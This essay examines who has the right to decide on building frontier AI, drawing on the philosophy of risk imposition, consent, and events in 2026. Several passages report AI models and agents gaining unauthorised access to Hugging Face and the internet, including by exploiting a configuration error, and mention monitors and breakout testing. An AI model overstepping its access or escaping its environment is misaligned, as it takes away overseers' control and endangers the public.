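# Democratic legitimacy and public participation in decisions to build frontier AI

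## What is being decided, and who decides it now?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Few companies train such models; those in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Leaders of some of these companies have said that the work could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People everywhere would bear that risk, though most have no connection with the companies and have never had the chance to accept or refuse it.

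The debate about the democratic legitimacy of frontier AI is over who has the right to decide for everyone else whether to build it, and what part the public should have in that decision. Philosophers have approached this through the ethics of exposing other people to danger, and political theorists through consent and representation. Governments have faced similar questions over nuclear power and other hazardous technologies. The question became a practical one for AI in 2026, when developers began to halt and restart training on safety grounds and a US government directive led one of them to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

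### The steps of the decision

A go/no-go decision determines whether anyone may train or release a given model or class of models. In practice, developers make this decision through a series of smaller ones, and each makes the next easier because they have already spent more money.

Building a frontier AI model begins with funding and starting a training run. Executives, overseen by a board and funded by investors, commit the computing capacity. The model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward signal for success. A developer can schedule these parts of the run separately, so it can finish one and hold back another.

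The decision to stop a run already under way may fall to whichever staff are on call. OpenAI's statement of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes automated monitors that track what the model does. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

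The developer then uses the model internally for research, testing and writing software, before any customer sees it. This step gets less attention than release and probably deserves more, because a model can harm outsiders before it is released. In July 2026, during testing, a large number of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models.

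The last decision is how widely to release the model. A developer may offer it to selected partners, then to paying customers, then to everyone. The developer may also publish the model's weights, the numbers that define the model. This form of release is the hardest to undo because anyone can keep a copy.

### Who holds the authority

The developer decides at each of these steps. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main document on catastrophic risk, describes the company's procedure. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. All of them answer to the company. OpenAI also writes the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it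 in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

US federal law does not require a general licence to train or release a model. The nearest thing to one is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified process to determine which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This clause restricts only how officials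 may read the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing statute, and powers under other laws remain in force.

The companies helped shape these terms. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* that a May draft provided for a 90-day review, that many AI companies preferred a shorter one, and that the major developers dealt directly with the White House while officials wrote the order.

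On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used one of those other powers. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing an export control that required the company to get US permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. It added that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which it understood to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the control on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the language of licensing when he wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI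 models* (2026). In the same weeks, at the government's request, OpenAI initially offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners whom the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, note that the Anthropic case raised legal questions about whether export controls can be used for this purpose.

So a form of permission does exist for releasing some models, but outsiders cannot look up when a developer needs it. The administration privately shared the framework that implements the June order with a handful of companies in early August and does not intend to publish it, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing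 system.

Other governments have taken different approaches. In China, Stanger writes, the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before public release and negotiates the real terms in private with a few national companies. The European Union's AI Act, which an elected parliament voted for, imposes assessment and reporting duties on the makers of the most capable models. A UK government institute tests advanced models, but its findings are only recommendations. None of these governments requires a developer to ask permission before starting a training run, continuing one or using the resulting model internally.

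### How large the developers say the risk is

In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, a figure New Humanist repeats in a survey of such estimates. This covers more than extinction, since a civilisation can collapse and leave survivors. In 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, called superhuman AI "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He attached no probability to that claim and has since sounded more optimistic. Both men signed a one-sentence public statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

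The companies' official language is more guarded. Anthropic's stated position is that people should assume future systems will be extremely dangerous until someone shows otherwise, which sets a burden of proof rather than making a forecast. OpenAI wrote in its August statement that deception, unauthorised access and similar behaviour in more capable models "will create increasingly serious risk", but it did not say how large that risk would be.

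Independent experts disagree with the developers and with one another. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years at 5 per cent, a figure New Humanist presents as conditional on someone achieving superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10 per cent if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Yann LeCun, an equally prominent researcher who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the danger smaller than that of an asteroid strike, well below 1 per cent, and dismisses the whole discussion.

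These estimates cover different outcomes, periods and conditions, so averaging them would be misleading, as would concluding that Hinton is twice as worried as the people in the survey. All of them are informed judgements, made without the record of past cases that supports an estimate of aircraft failure. Even a low estimate can matter, because a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to about eight million expected deaths. LeCun's asteroid comparison may imply a far smaller chance, and someone who shares his view will see little need for the public's permission. Whoever makes the decision must therefore also decide which estimate to rely on.

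### How companies and officials stopped and started in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted some uses of its frontier models in research, paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. It also did so because it determined on 7 August that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its framework classes as critical. OpenAI made all these decisions itself and described them to the public afterwards. Anthropic also paused part of its work after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, and had resumed most of it by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In the same episode, the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body, separately reported that Mythos 5 had acted without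 authorisation on the live internet in one of its tests, but the institute had no power to order a halt.

Another stop followed in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public heard of the restart on 23 October. One day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety but had no veto over OpenAI's decision, had reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it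 had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In each of these cases, the company chose to stop out of caution. Even a reader who agrees with those choices may ask what would have happened if the companies' leaders had judged the same evidence differently.

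Between these episodes, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement of AI models across the industry. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Altman agreed within hours and made the same pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) identify a weakness in the pledge, which is that the developers engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use. Amodei spoke of "democratic coordination" on safety limits, but the commitment he and Altman made involved no legislature or members of the public.

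An elected official became involved on 29 September, when Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance (Mondaq, *Trump's AI Accord*). Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December and set deadlines of the end of 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The companies also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the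 January date.

The accord involved the president but not Congress. It covers how companies check their models, and it gives no one outside a company the power to decide that a model must not exist. The public comes closest to taking part through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose creation Trump announced on 4 October. The group is to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, among others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

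### Wise, permissible, and whose decision

Arguments about these events often fail to separate three questions. The first is whether building a frontier model is wise, meaning that the likely benefits, such as faster medical research, justify the likely harms. The second is whether building it is permissible, given that it exposes people to a chance of death without their consent. A project can be likely to do more good than harm overall and still wrong the people it endangers. The third is who has standing, that is, a moral or legal right to make the decision or object to it.

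Two disputes from 2026 show that who should decide is a separate question from whether the decision was right. In April Anthropic declined to release its most capable model to the public and instead offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger grants that this "may well have been the responsible course", but objects that a single private firm made such a consequential choice alone, with no public deliberation and no one to answer to. In its reply to the June directive, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It objected that this order was mistaken and had followed no such process. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with a similar request and warned that oversight of this kind "should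 not become the long-term default".

Whether a model is safe and who should decide whether to build it are partly separate questions. Better safety tests will not settle who should decide, and people could follow a perfect procedure and still approve a dangerous model. But the questions are related, because if a risk is grave enough and the benefit slight, perhaps nobody is entitled to impose it, however good the procedure.

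### Two senses of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate in the moral sense if the decider had the right to make it, even though it binds or endangers others. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people accept it. A court may have the right to issue a judgment that most citizens resent, and a company may do something popular that it had no right to do. Surveys can measure acceptance but cannot by themselves establish a right, although some theories of democracy make people's agreement part of what confers one.

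Legitimacy and acceptance are easy to confuse because people who want public trust often propose the same remedies as people who want accountability. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed the June order by saying that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions "to promote accountability and public trust". Accountability bears on the right to decide, while trust is a form of acceptance, which a company can earn with good products or good publicity. Below, "legitimacy" means the right to decide, not acceptance.

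### Forms of public participation

The main ways for the public to take part in a decision range from commenting when invited to deciding the matter by a binding vote.

| Form | Who takes part | What they do | What happens with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who cares to respond | Send comments on a proposal | Officials read the comments, then decide |
| Opinion poll | A sample of the population | Answer set questions, usually with no preparation | Officials may use or ignore the percentages |
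| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Answer questions, study a balanced briefing, discuss it, then answer again | Researchers report how opinion changed; officials decide |
| Citizens' assembly | A group chosen by lot | Hear evidence, discuss it, then write and vote on joint recommendations | A government or parliament responds, and may promise in advance to act |
| Referendum | All eligible voters | Vote on a fixed question | The result binds if the law so provides |

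Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and the usually smaller citizens' juries are all mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence and discuss a question. Choosing by lot reaches people who would never write to a ministry. Respondents to a consultation choose themselves, so companies, campaigners and unusually worried people tend to be over-represented, and a count of the responses is a poor guide to what the population thinks. An opinion poll corrects for this self-selection, but people may form their answers on the spot.

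Participants' knowledge of the subject does not increase with their influence over the outcome. Voters in a referendum, which can carry the most force, may have read nothing about the subject, while participants in a deliberative poll may have spent a weekend on the evidence and have no power at all. The question put to them also matters. A citizens' assembly could be asked "What worries you about AI?" or "May this company train this model?", but only the second is a go/no-go decision. The Super Intelligence Force's work with consumer and religious groups belongs at the consultation end of the scale, and it is narrower than an ordinary consultation if officials choose whom to hear. Landemore and Tang want something much further along the scale, a citizens' assembly drawn from all of humanity and independent of both developers and national governments.

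## Does exposing people to a risk of catastrophe wrong them?

The objection to building frontier models without the public's agreement is an argument with four premises:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, unless whoever does it has some further justification.
2. Building frontier AI exposes everyone to such a risk.
3. Not everyone has consented.
4. Developers have no further justification.

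If all four premises are true, developers wrong other people by building these models, even if the models later prove harmless. Whether people have a complaint at all depends on the first two, and that question comes before whether a vote or a government could address the complaint.

Much of the support for the first premise comes from cases in which nobody gets hurt. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) describes one that philosophers often use. A friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun does not fire, and you never learn of it. Most people think the friend has wronged you, although he has not injured you. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk".

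### The problem of paralysis

Everyone regularly exposes other people to small risks of death. A driver may hit a pedestrian, an aircraft may fall on a house, and a gas stove may explode and kill the neighbours. If people have a right not to be exposed to such risks, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may drive, fly or cook with gas without the consent of everyone nearby. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. An opponent of frontier AI who appeals to such a right needs to define it so that developing frontier AI violates it but ordinary driving does not.

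In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He was defending natural rights, which people hold whether or not any law recognises them. One proposal is that an action violates your rights if the expected harm to you, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches some fixed amount. Nozick could not find a basis for the amount. In the natural-rights tradition, even stealing a penny violates a right, so the tradition has no smallest harm from which to derive a limit. He thought it difficult even to imagine a principled way of drawing the line.

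Without a line between acceptable and unacceptable risks, a society can ban a risky activity, permit it if those responsible compensate the people they injure, or permit it if they compensate everyone they expose, injured or not. Compensating only the injured makes no sense for a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Nozick suggested that if no payment can make up for death, the next best arrangement might be to pay everyone who runs the risk. A frontier AI developer would then owe something to eight billion people in advance. Nozick expected such payments to be enormously expensive to work out, even for ordinary risks.

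Nozick also considered a solution from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. Fried argued that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death because each gains the freedom to impose such risks in pursuing their own ends. Nozick replied that children who die from these risks never get to use that freedom. Fried's argument fits frontier AI even less well. Almost everyone drives or rides in cars, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the rest of the world gets no matching freedom to endanger those companies.

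Nozick drew a similar distinction when he asked whether a society must compensate people whose dangerous activities it bans. He thought it must compensate someone with epilepsy if it forbids them to drive, because driving is a normal part of almost everyone's life. He thought it owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer it stops from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Training a frontier model looks more like the dangerous process. But Nozick admitted that the distinction depends on how one describes the activity, since the manufacturer is also "earning a living". A developer could similarly say that it is only writing software.

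The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, he argues that a figure for "objective risk" cannot capture everything that matters ethically. Such a figure omits who gets the benefits, which his criterion takes into account. A pedestrian gains from the roads that endanger her, but a farmer who never uses a frontier model may get nothing in return for bearing the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in the company that trains it. A developer could try to meet the criterion by spreading the benefits, for instance through cheap medicines, but showing that total benefits exceed total harms would not be enough.

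### Rights on a sliding scale

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, avoids paralysis by accepting that people may sometimes infringe a right. Suppose you are on holiday and I need a little of a drug that you own to save my life. I may take it, although I infringe your right and owe you compensation. McCarthy takes from Thomson the idea that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right. To measure the burden of a risk, he multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results. A 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm therefore counts the same as a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm.

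People can then have a right against every imposed risk, and driving remains permissible because even a very small benefit justifies so small a burden. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. For some burdens, such as a high dose of radiation, no benefit is normally large enough.

Thomson objected to a right against all risks because it seems wrong to say that a driver infringes your rights by imposing a one in ten million risk on you as she passes. She also rejected a right against high risks only. McCarthy argues against that narrower right with an example. Smith can dump a noxious chemical in a pond, which gives his neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or pour it into a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. If only risks of 1 in 100,000 or more count as high, Smith infringes his neighbour's right if he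 uses the pond but infringes nobody's right if he uses the river. Yet using the river is surely no better, since it would cause one expected death, a hundred thousand times as many as using the pond.

The river case matters for AI because a developer might say that the risk to any one person is tiny. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) applies the ethics of risk to AI companies and makes a similar calculation for the whole world. If a new model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He considers that a very high toll for a single product, but he would not condemn the release on this calculation alone, because philosophers disagree about how to handle very small chances of enormous losses.

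McCarthy's theory is incomplete on the points that matter most for AI. He relies largely on intuition to decide when a good "sufficiently" outweighs a burden, and he concedes that nobody has a clear account of how the rights of many people add up. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the two main ways to avoid paralysis, a threshold for risk and a duty to compensate for every infringement, and finds neither adequate. McCarthy's theory also gives developers some support, because he allows that intending a harm may be worse than merely foreseeing it. This would explain why a man may take a Sunday drive that gives Jones a one in a million chance of death, but may not point a gun with a million chambers at Jones for the same pleasure. Developers resemble the driver, since they do not want the catastrophe.

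Even so, a version of the first premise holds. Anyone who imposes a grave risk must have a justification that the people exposed can examine, and a greater risk needs a stronger justification. McCarthy adds that others may use proportionate force to stop someone who impermissibly infringes rights by imposing risk, and that governments may punish the infringement. If he is right, the people exposed have standing to object, and a state need not wait until somebody has died to restrain a developer on their behalf.

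### Having someone else's life in one's hands

Other philosophers locate the wrong in the relationship between the person who imposes a risk and the person who bears it. Maheshwari and Nyholm survey several of these views. Aaron James stresses that people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to risk, and Rahul Kumar writes that a drunk driver wrongs you by taking your life in his hands. John Oberdiek argues that the driver claims an authority over your life that belongs to you. Oberdiek also compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps in their path, which leaves them fewer safe ways to live. Maria Paola Ferretti also focuses on the lost options, but describes them as a loss of freedom from outside obstacles.

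Oberdiek's comparison doesn't fit AI well. Someone who hears of a trap on one street can take another, but nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. This may make the intrusion worse, because every option carries the danger. But if the probability is low, the intrusion may be slighter, because each option remains nearly as safe as before. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* argues that risks of the kind Oberdiek describes do not harm anyone, because they depend on the evidence a reasonable person would use. If there was never a trap on the street, it is hard to see how evidence of one could have made the street less safe.

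Maheshwari and Nyholm propose a different account, based on an experiment with self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona. Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules, and Arizona did not require anyone to consult local people. One car nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a resident, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". On this account, the companies dominated the residents because they held power over them that the residents could not control. Such domination has three features: a difference in power, dependence that the weaker party cannot easily escape, and power that the stronger party can use at will and without penalty. The standard example is an enslaved man with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes with him, the man is unfree because the master could.

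OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was uncomfortably close to that of the kind master. It paused training when it judged the danger too great and restarted when it was satisfied, and the public depended on its judgement both times. Its power was not wholly unchecked, since the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, so such checks reduce it if people can rely on them and have access to them.

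Maheshwari and Nyholm's account explains why people may have a complaint even when a risk is small or a company behaves well. It is less helpful for deciding how much risk is too much. A gamble with everyone's life could be reckless even under perfect outside control, so the size of the risk and the control over it need separate justifications. They offer domination as a complement to the other accounts.

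### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism is the view that people should act on principles they can justify to each person affected. Its best-known version comes from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, the central claim is that an act is wrong if and because it cannot be justified to others. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one, and most deny that many people's small benefits can add up to outweigh one person's death.

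Contractualists can compare people's complaints about a risk by looking at their prospects beforehand or at the outcomes. Ex ante contractualism, which Frick (2015) developed in *Contractualism and social risk*, uses each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, so a small chance of death gives a person only a small complaint. Under ex post contractualism, a person who dies has a complaint that reflects the full harm of death, however unlikely it was that she in particular would die.

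Two imaginary cases show why this matters. In case A, a project gives each of eight billion people an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of death. About 800,000 people will almost certainly die, and the total is very unlikely to differ from that by more than 3,000. In case B, there is a single 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight billion die, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths. Each project also gives every person a modest benefit, such as a somewhat more comfortable life, that is large enough to make their risk worth taking.

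Under ex ante contractualism, both projects are permissible, even though 800,000 people will die in case A. Neither project makes anyone's prospects worse overall, so no individual has a complaint strong enough to stop it.

Ex post contractualists have to give advice before the outcome is known, so they often discount each possible complaint by the probability that somebody will end up with it. In case A somebody will certainly die, so the complaint keeps its full force and outweighs any number of modest comforts, which makes the project wrong. In case B there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone will have such a complaint, so the complaint has a ten-thousandth of its full force. By this method, the gamble on extinction is far easier to justify than the near-certain deaths of 800,000 people. If ex post contractualists refuse to discount at all, they forbid case B as well, but they also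 forbid almost everything else, which brings back the problem of paralysis.

Each view has serious critics. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the ex ante view has implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, reports the objection that it gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who people are. Suppose a sealed envelope in case A contains the names of the 800,000 who will die. On the ex ante view, nobody has a strong complaint while it stays shut. If someone opens it, those on the list face certain death and the project becomes wrong, although the number of deaths has not changed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation.

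Critics of the ex post view point out that air travel will certainly kill somebody, yet few people want to ban it. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the view as still tenable despite this problem. Scanlon's own answer appeals to care. In a passage reproduced in *Risks and impositions*, he considers a principle that allows risky projects if those in charge have taken enough precautions. The injured have a reason to reject this principle, but other people have a reason to reject stricter rules that would deprive them of the benefits. Suikkanen would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

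The other approaches divide over the two cases as well:

| Approach | How the cases compare | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Count expected deaths among people now alive | Alike | Extinction counts only for the number of people it kills |
| Count the loss of future generations too | B is far worse | Even a small chance of extinction needs an immense benefit to justify it |
| McCarthy's sliding scale | Alike, if the rights of many people add up in the same way | The benefits must justify eight billion infringements together |
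| Ex ante contractualism | Alike | A developer may proceed if everyone's prospects improve enough |
| Ex post contractualism with discounting | A is far worse | Harms sure to kill somebody weigh more than an unlikely extinction |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm on domination | Alike, since what matters is who controls the risk | Developers need outside checks even if the risk is low |

Extinction by AI would be an instance of case B, while a model that helps many separate criminals to kill would be closer to case A. Neither form of contractualism explains why B would be plainly worse, so anyone who thinks it is must appeal to something only extinction destroys, such as the lives of future people. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in case B means an expected loss of a trillion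 lives. But Häggström now regards arguments about the distant future as an impractical detour, because he thinks the threat to people alive today is reason enough to act.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery?

Häggström's own case against the companies starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision, which was still to come when he wrote, on whether to release GPT-5. He grants that the benefits of a new model are far greater than saving five minutes, but argues that the potential losses are also far greater, that nobody knows the probability, and that the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers. He puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages and concludes that the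 companies are acting impermissibly.

Häggström does not think the risk must be zero. He discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction she would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's is 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Nozick noticed the same difficulty with everyday risks, where acts that are each too safe to worry anyone can be dangerous in total, and no single person is responsible for the total. A limit on AI risk therefore has to cover all developers over a period of years, and no single company can set or keep such a limit.

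Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likens developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, which superintelligence might bring. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence shortens average life expectancy only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 97 per cent, given his assumptions about how long people would live if all went well. He treats this model as a starting point because it ignores, among other things, how the gains are distributed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as defending acceleration, which he calls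 "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's argument most weakens the taxi comparison, in which only a short delay is weighed against the risk. If he is right about the benefits, an ex ante contractualist may have to accept a large risk. But she can't justify that risk by a rise in average life expectancy alone, because she must answer whoever has the strongest complaint. An 85-year-old with heart disease might take a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse, and each could complain if the other's preference prevailed. The surgery comparison also doesn't refute the first premise, because a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking wrongs him even if the operation was worth the risk.

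### Does disagreement about the probability matter?

The second premise depends on there being a serious risk, which some experts deny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, offers some evidence that there is one. If current practice continued, the experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Even with cost-effective precautions in place, they put all 24 above 5 per cent. "Catastrophic" covered a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these figures don't show how likely mass deaths are. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers and to governments and other regulators. The paper notes that vulnerability and responsibility are divided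 in the same way in aviation and nuclear power, but that established mechanisms protect the public there.

If LeCun is right and the danger is negligible, have developers who believed otherwise imposed a risk on anyone? Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable", and the test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

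If only the facts matter, the physicists exposed nobody to that danger. Thomson took this possibility seriously. In *Imposing Risks*, she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that turning on the stove was permissible and that she ought not to have caused the death. McCarthy reports that she found it very hard to see what is wrong with judging actions by their actual consequences, though she did not endorse the view.

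Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have after investigating with proper care, according to a Jotwell review of his book. This seems the better standard for decisions made in advance, because nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts no one yet knows. It also explains why someone who aims what he reasonably believes is a loaded gun at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger does wrong even if the gun is empty. By the same standard, the physicists did gamble with everyone's life. Developers who say their own work could cause human extinction can hardly defend it on the grounds that the danger may turn out not to exist.

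A reasonable person also has to account for the disagreement itself. Suppose she thinks it 99 per cent likely that AI poses no danger and 1 per cent likely that the chance of extinction is 5 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 1 in 2,000, which is five times the risk in case B, or four million expected deaths. To reject the second premise on grounds of probability, she would have to be almost certain that the worried experts are wrong. This reasoning has a limit, because anyone can invent a disaster and demand that others give it some small probability. It has force here because those who give high estimates include leading researchers and the heads of the AI companies.

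Ignorance about AI may also differ from ordinary chance. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer argues that contractualists should discount complaints by objective risk, the chances that exist in the world, and not by epistemic risk, which reflects only what people do not know. Whether a given training method produces a model with dangerous aims may already be settled, even if nobody knows the answer. If so, a low estimate of the risk reflects the developer's ignorance, and on Steuwer's view it would not by itself weaken anyone's complaint.

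Developers can also reply that a rival will build the same model anyway, so their own work adds little danger. But even if that is true of each company, the companies together can still cause a catastrophe. The reply therefore bears more on how much blame each company deserves than on whether the industry endangers people. Häggström says this reasoning explains the companies' behavior but does not excuse it.

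Disagreement is a bigger problem for any attempt to say how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define acceptance criteria that relate meaningfully to harms, and how to weigh competing aims when uncertainty is high. It includes affected members of the public among those who should work on the criteria. Häggström would require developers to show before release that the risk is small. This is sensible because developers choose to create the danger and know most about it, but someone still has to decide what counts as small and whether the developer has shown it.

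## Can a whole public consent to such a risk?

A developer could answer most of these complaints by showing that people had agreed to the risk. A surgeon may expose a patient to serious danger if the patient understands the operation and has asked for it. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, examined whether consent can also justify centralised decisions, in which one body sets the level of risk for a large population. He thought consent was the most promising justification because appeals to justice, rights or efficiency were unlikely to settle how safe is safe enough. Nobody can obtain the actual consent of so many people, so MacLean turned to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He described three models, each of which can justify more than the last but is also more controversial.

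*Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986) points out that legislatures created most regulatory agencies, but not to do whatever they pleased. It is also unclear, according to the paper, how these agencies can appeal to the consent of people who disagree with one another. A company that trains frontier models has a weaker claim to public consent, because no legislature gave it the job.

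### What doctors have to ask for

During the 20th century, informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, was an influential step in medical research. It begins: "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". Valid consent in medicine usually has four conditions.

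| Condition | In a clinical trial | With frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Doctors explain the procedure, its known risks and the alternatives | Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and outsiders depend largely on what developers publish |
| Understanding | The volunteer grasps the choice well enough to weigh it by her own values | Most people have never had a briefing, and leading researchers disagree |
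| Freedom to refuse | She can say no and still receive ordinary care | Nobody can decline a risk that reaches everyone |
| Ability to withdraw | She can leave at any point | Giving up AI products does not reduce a person's exposure |

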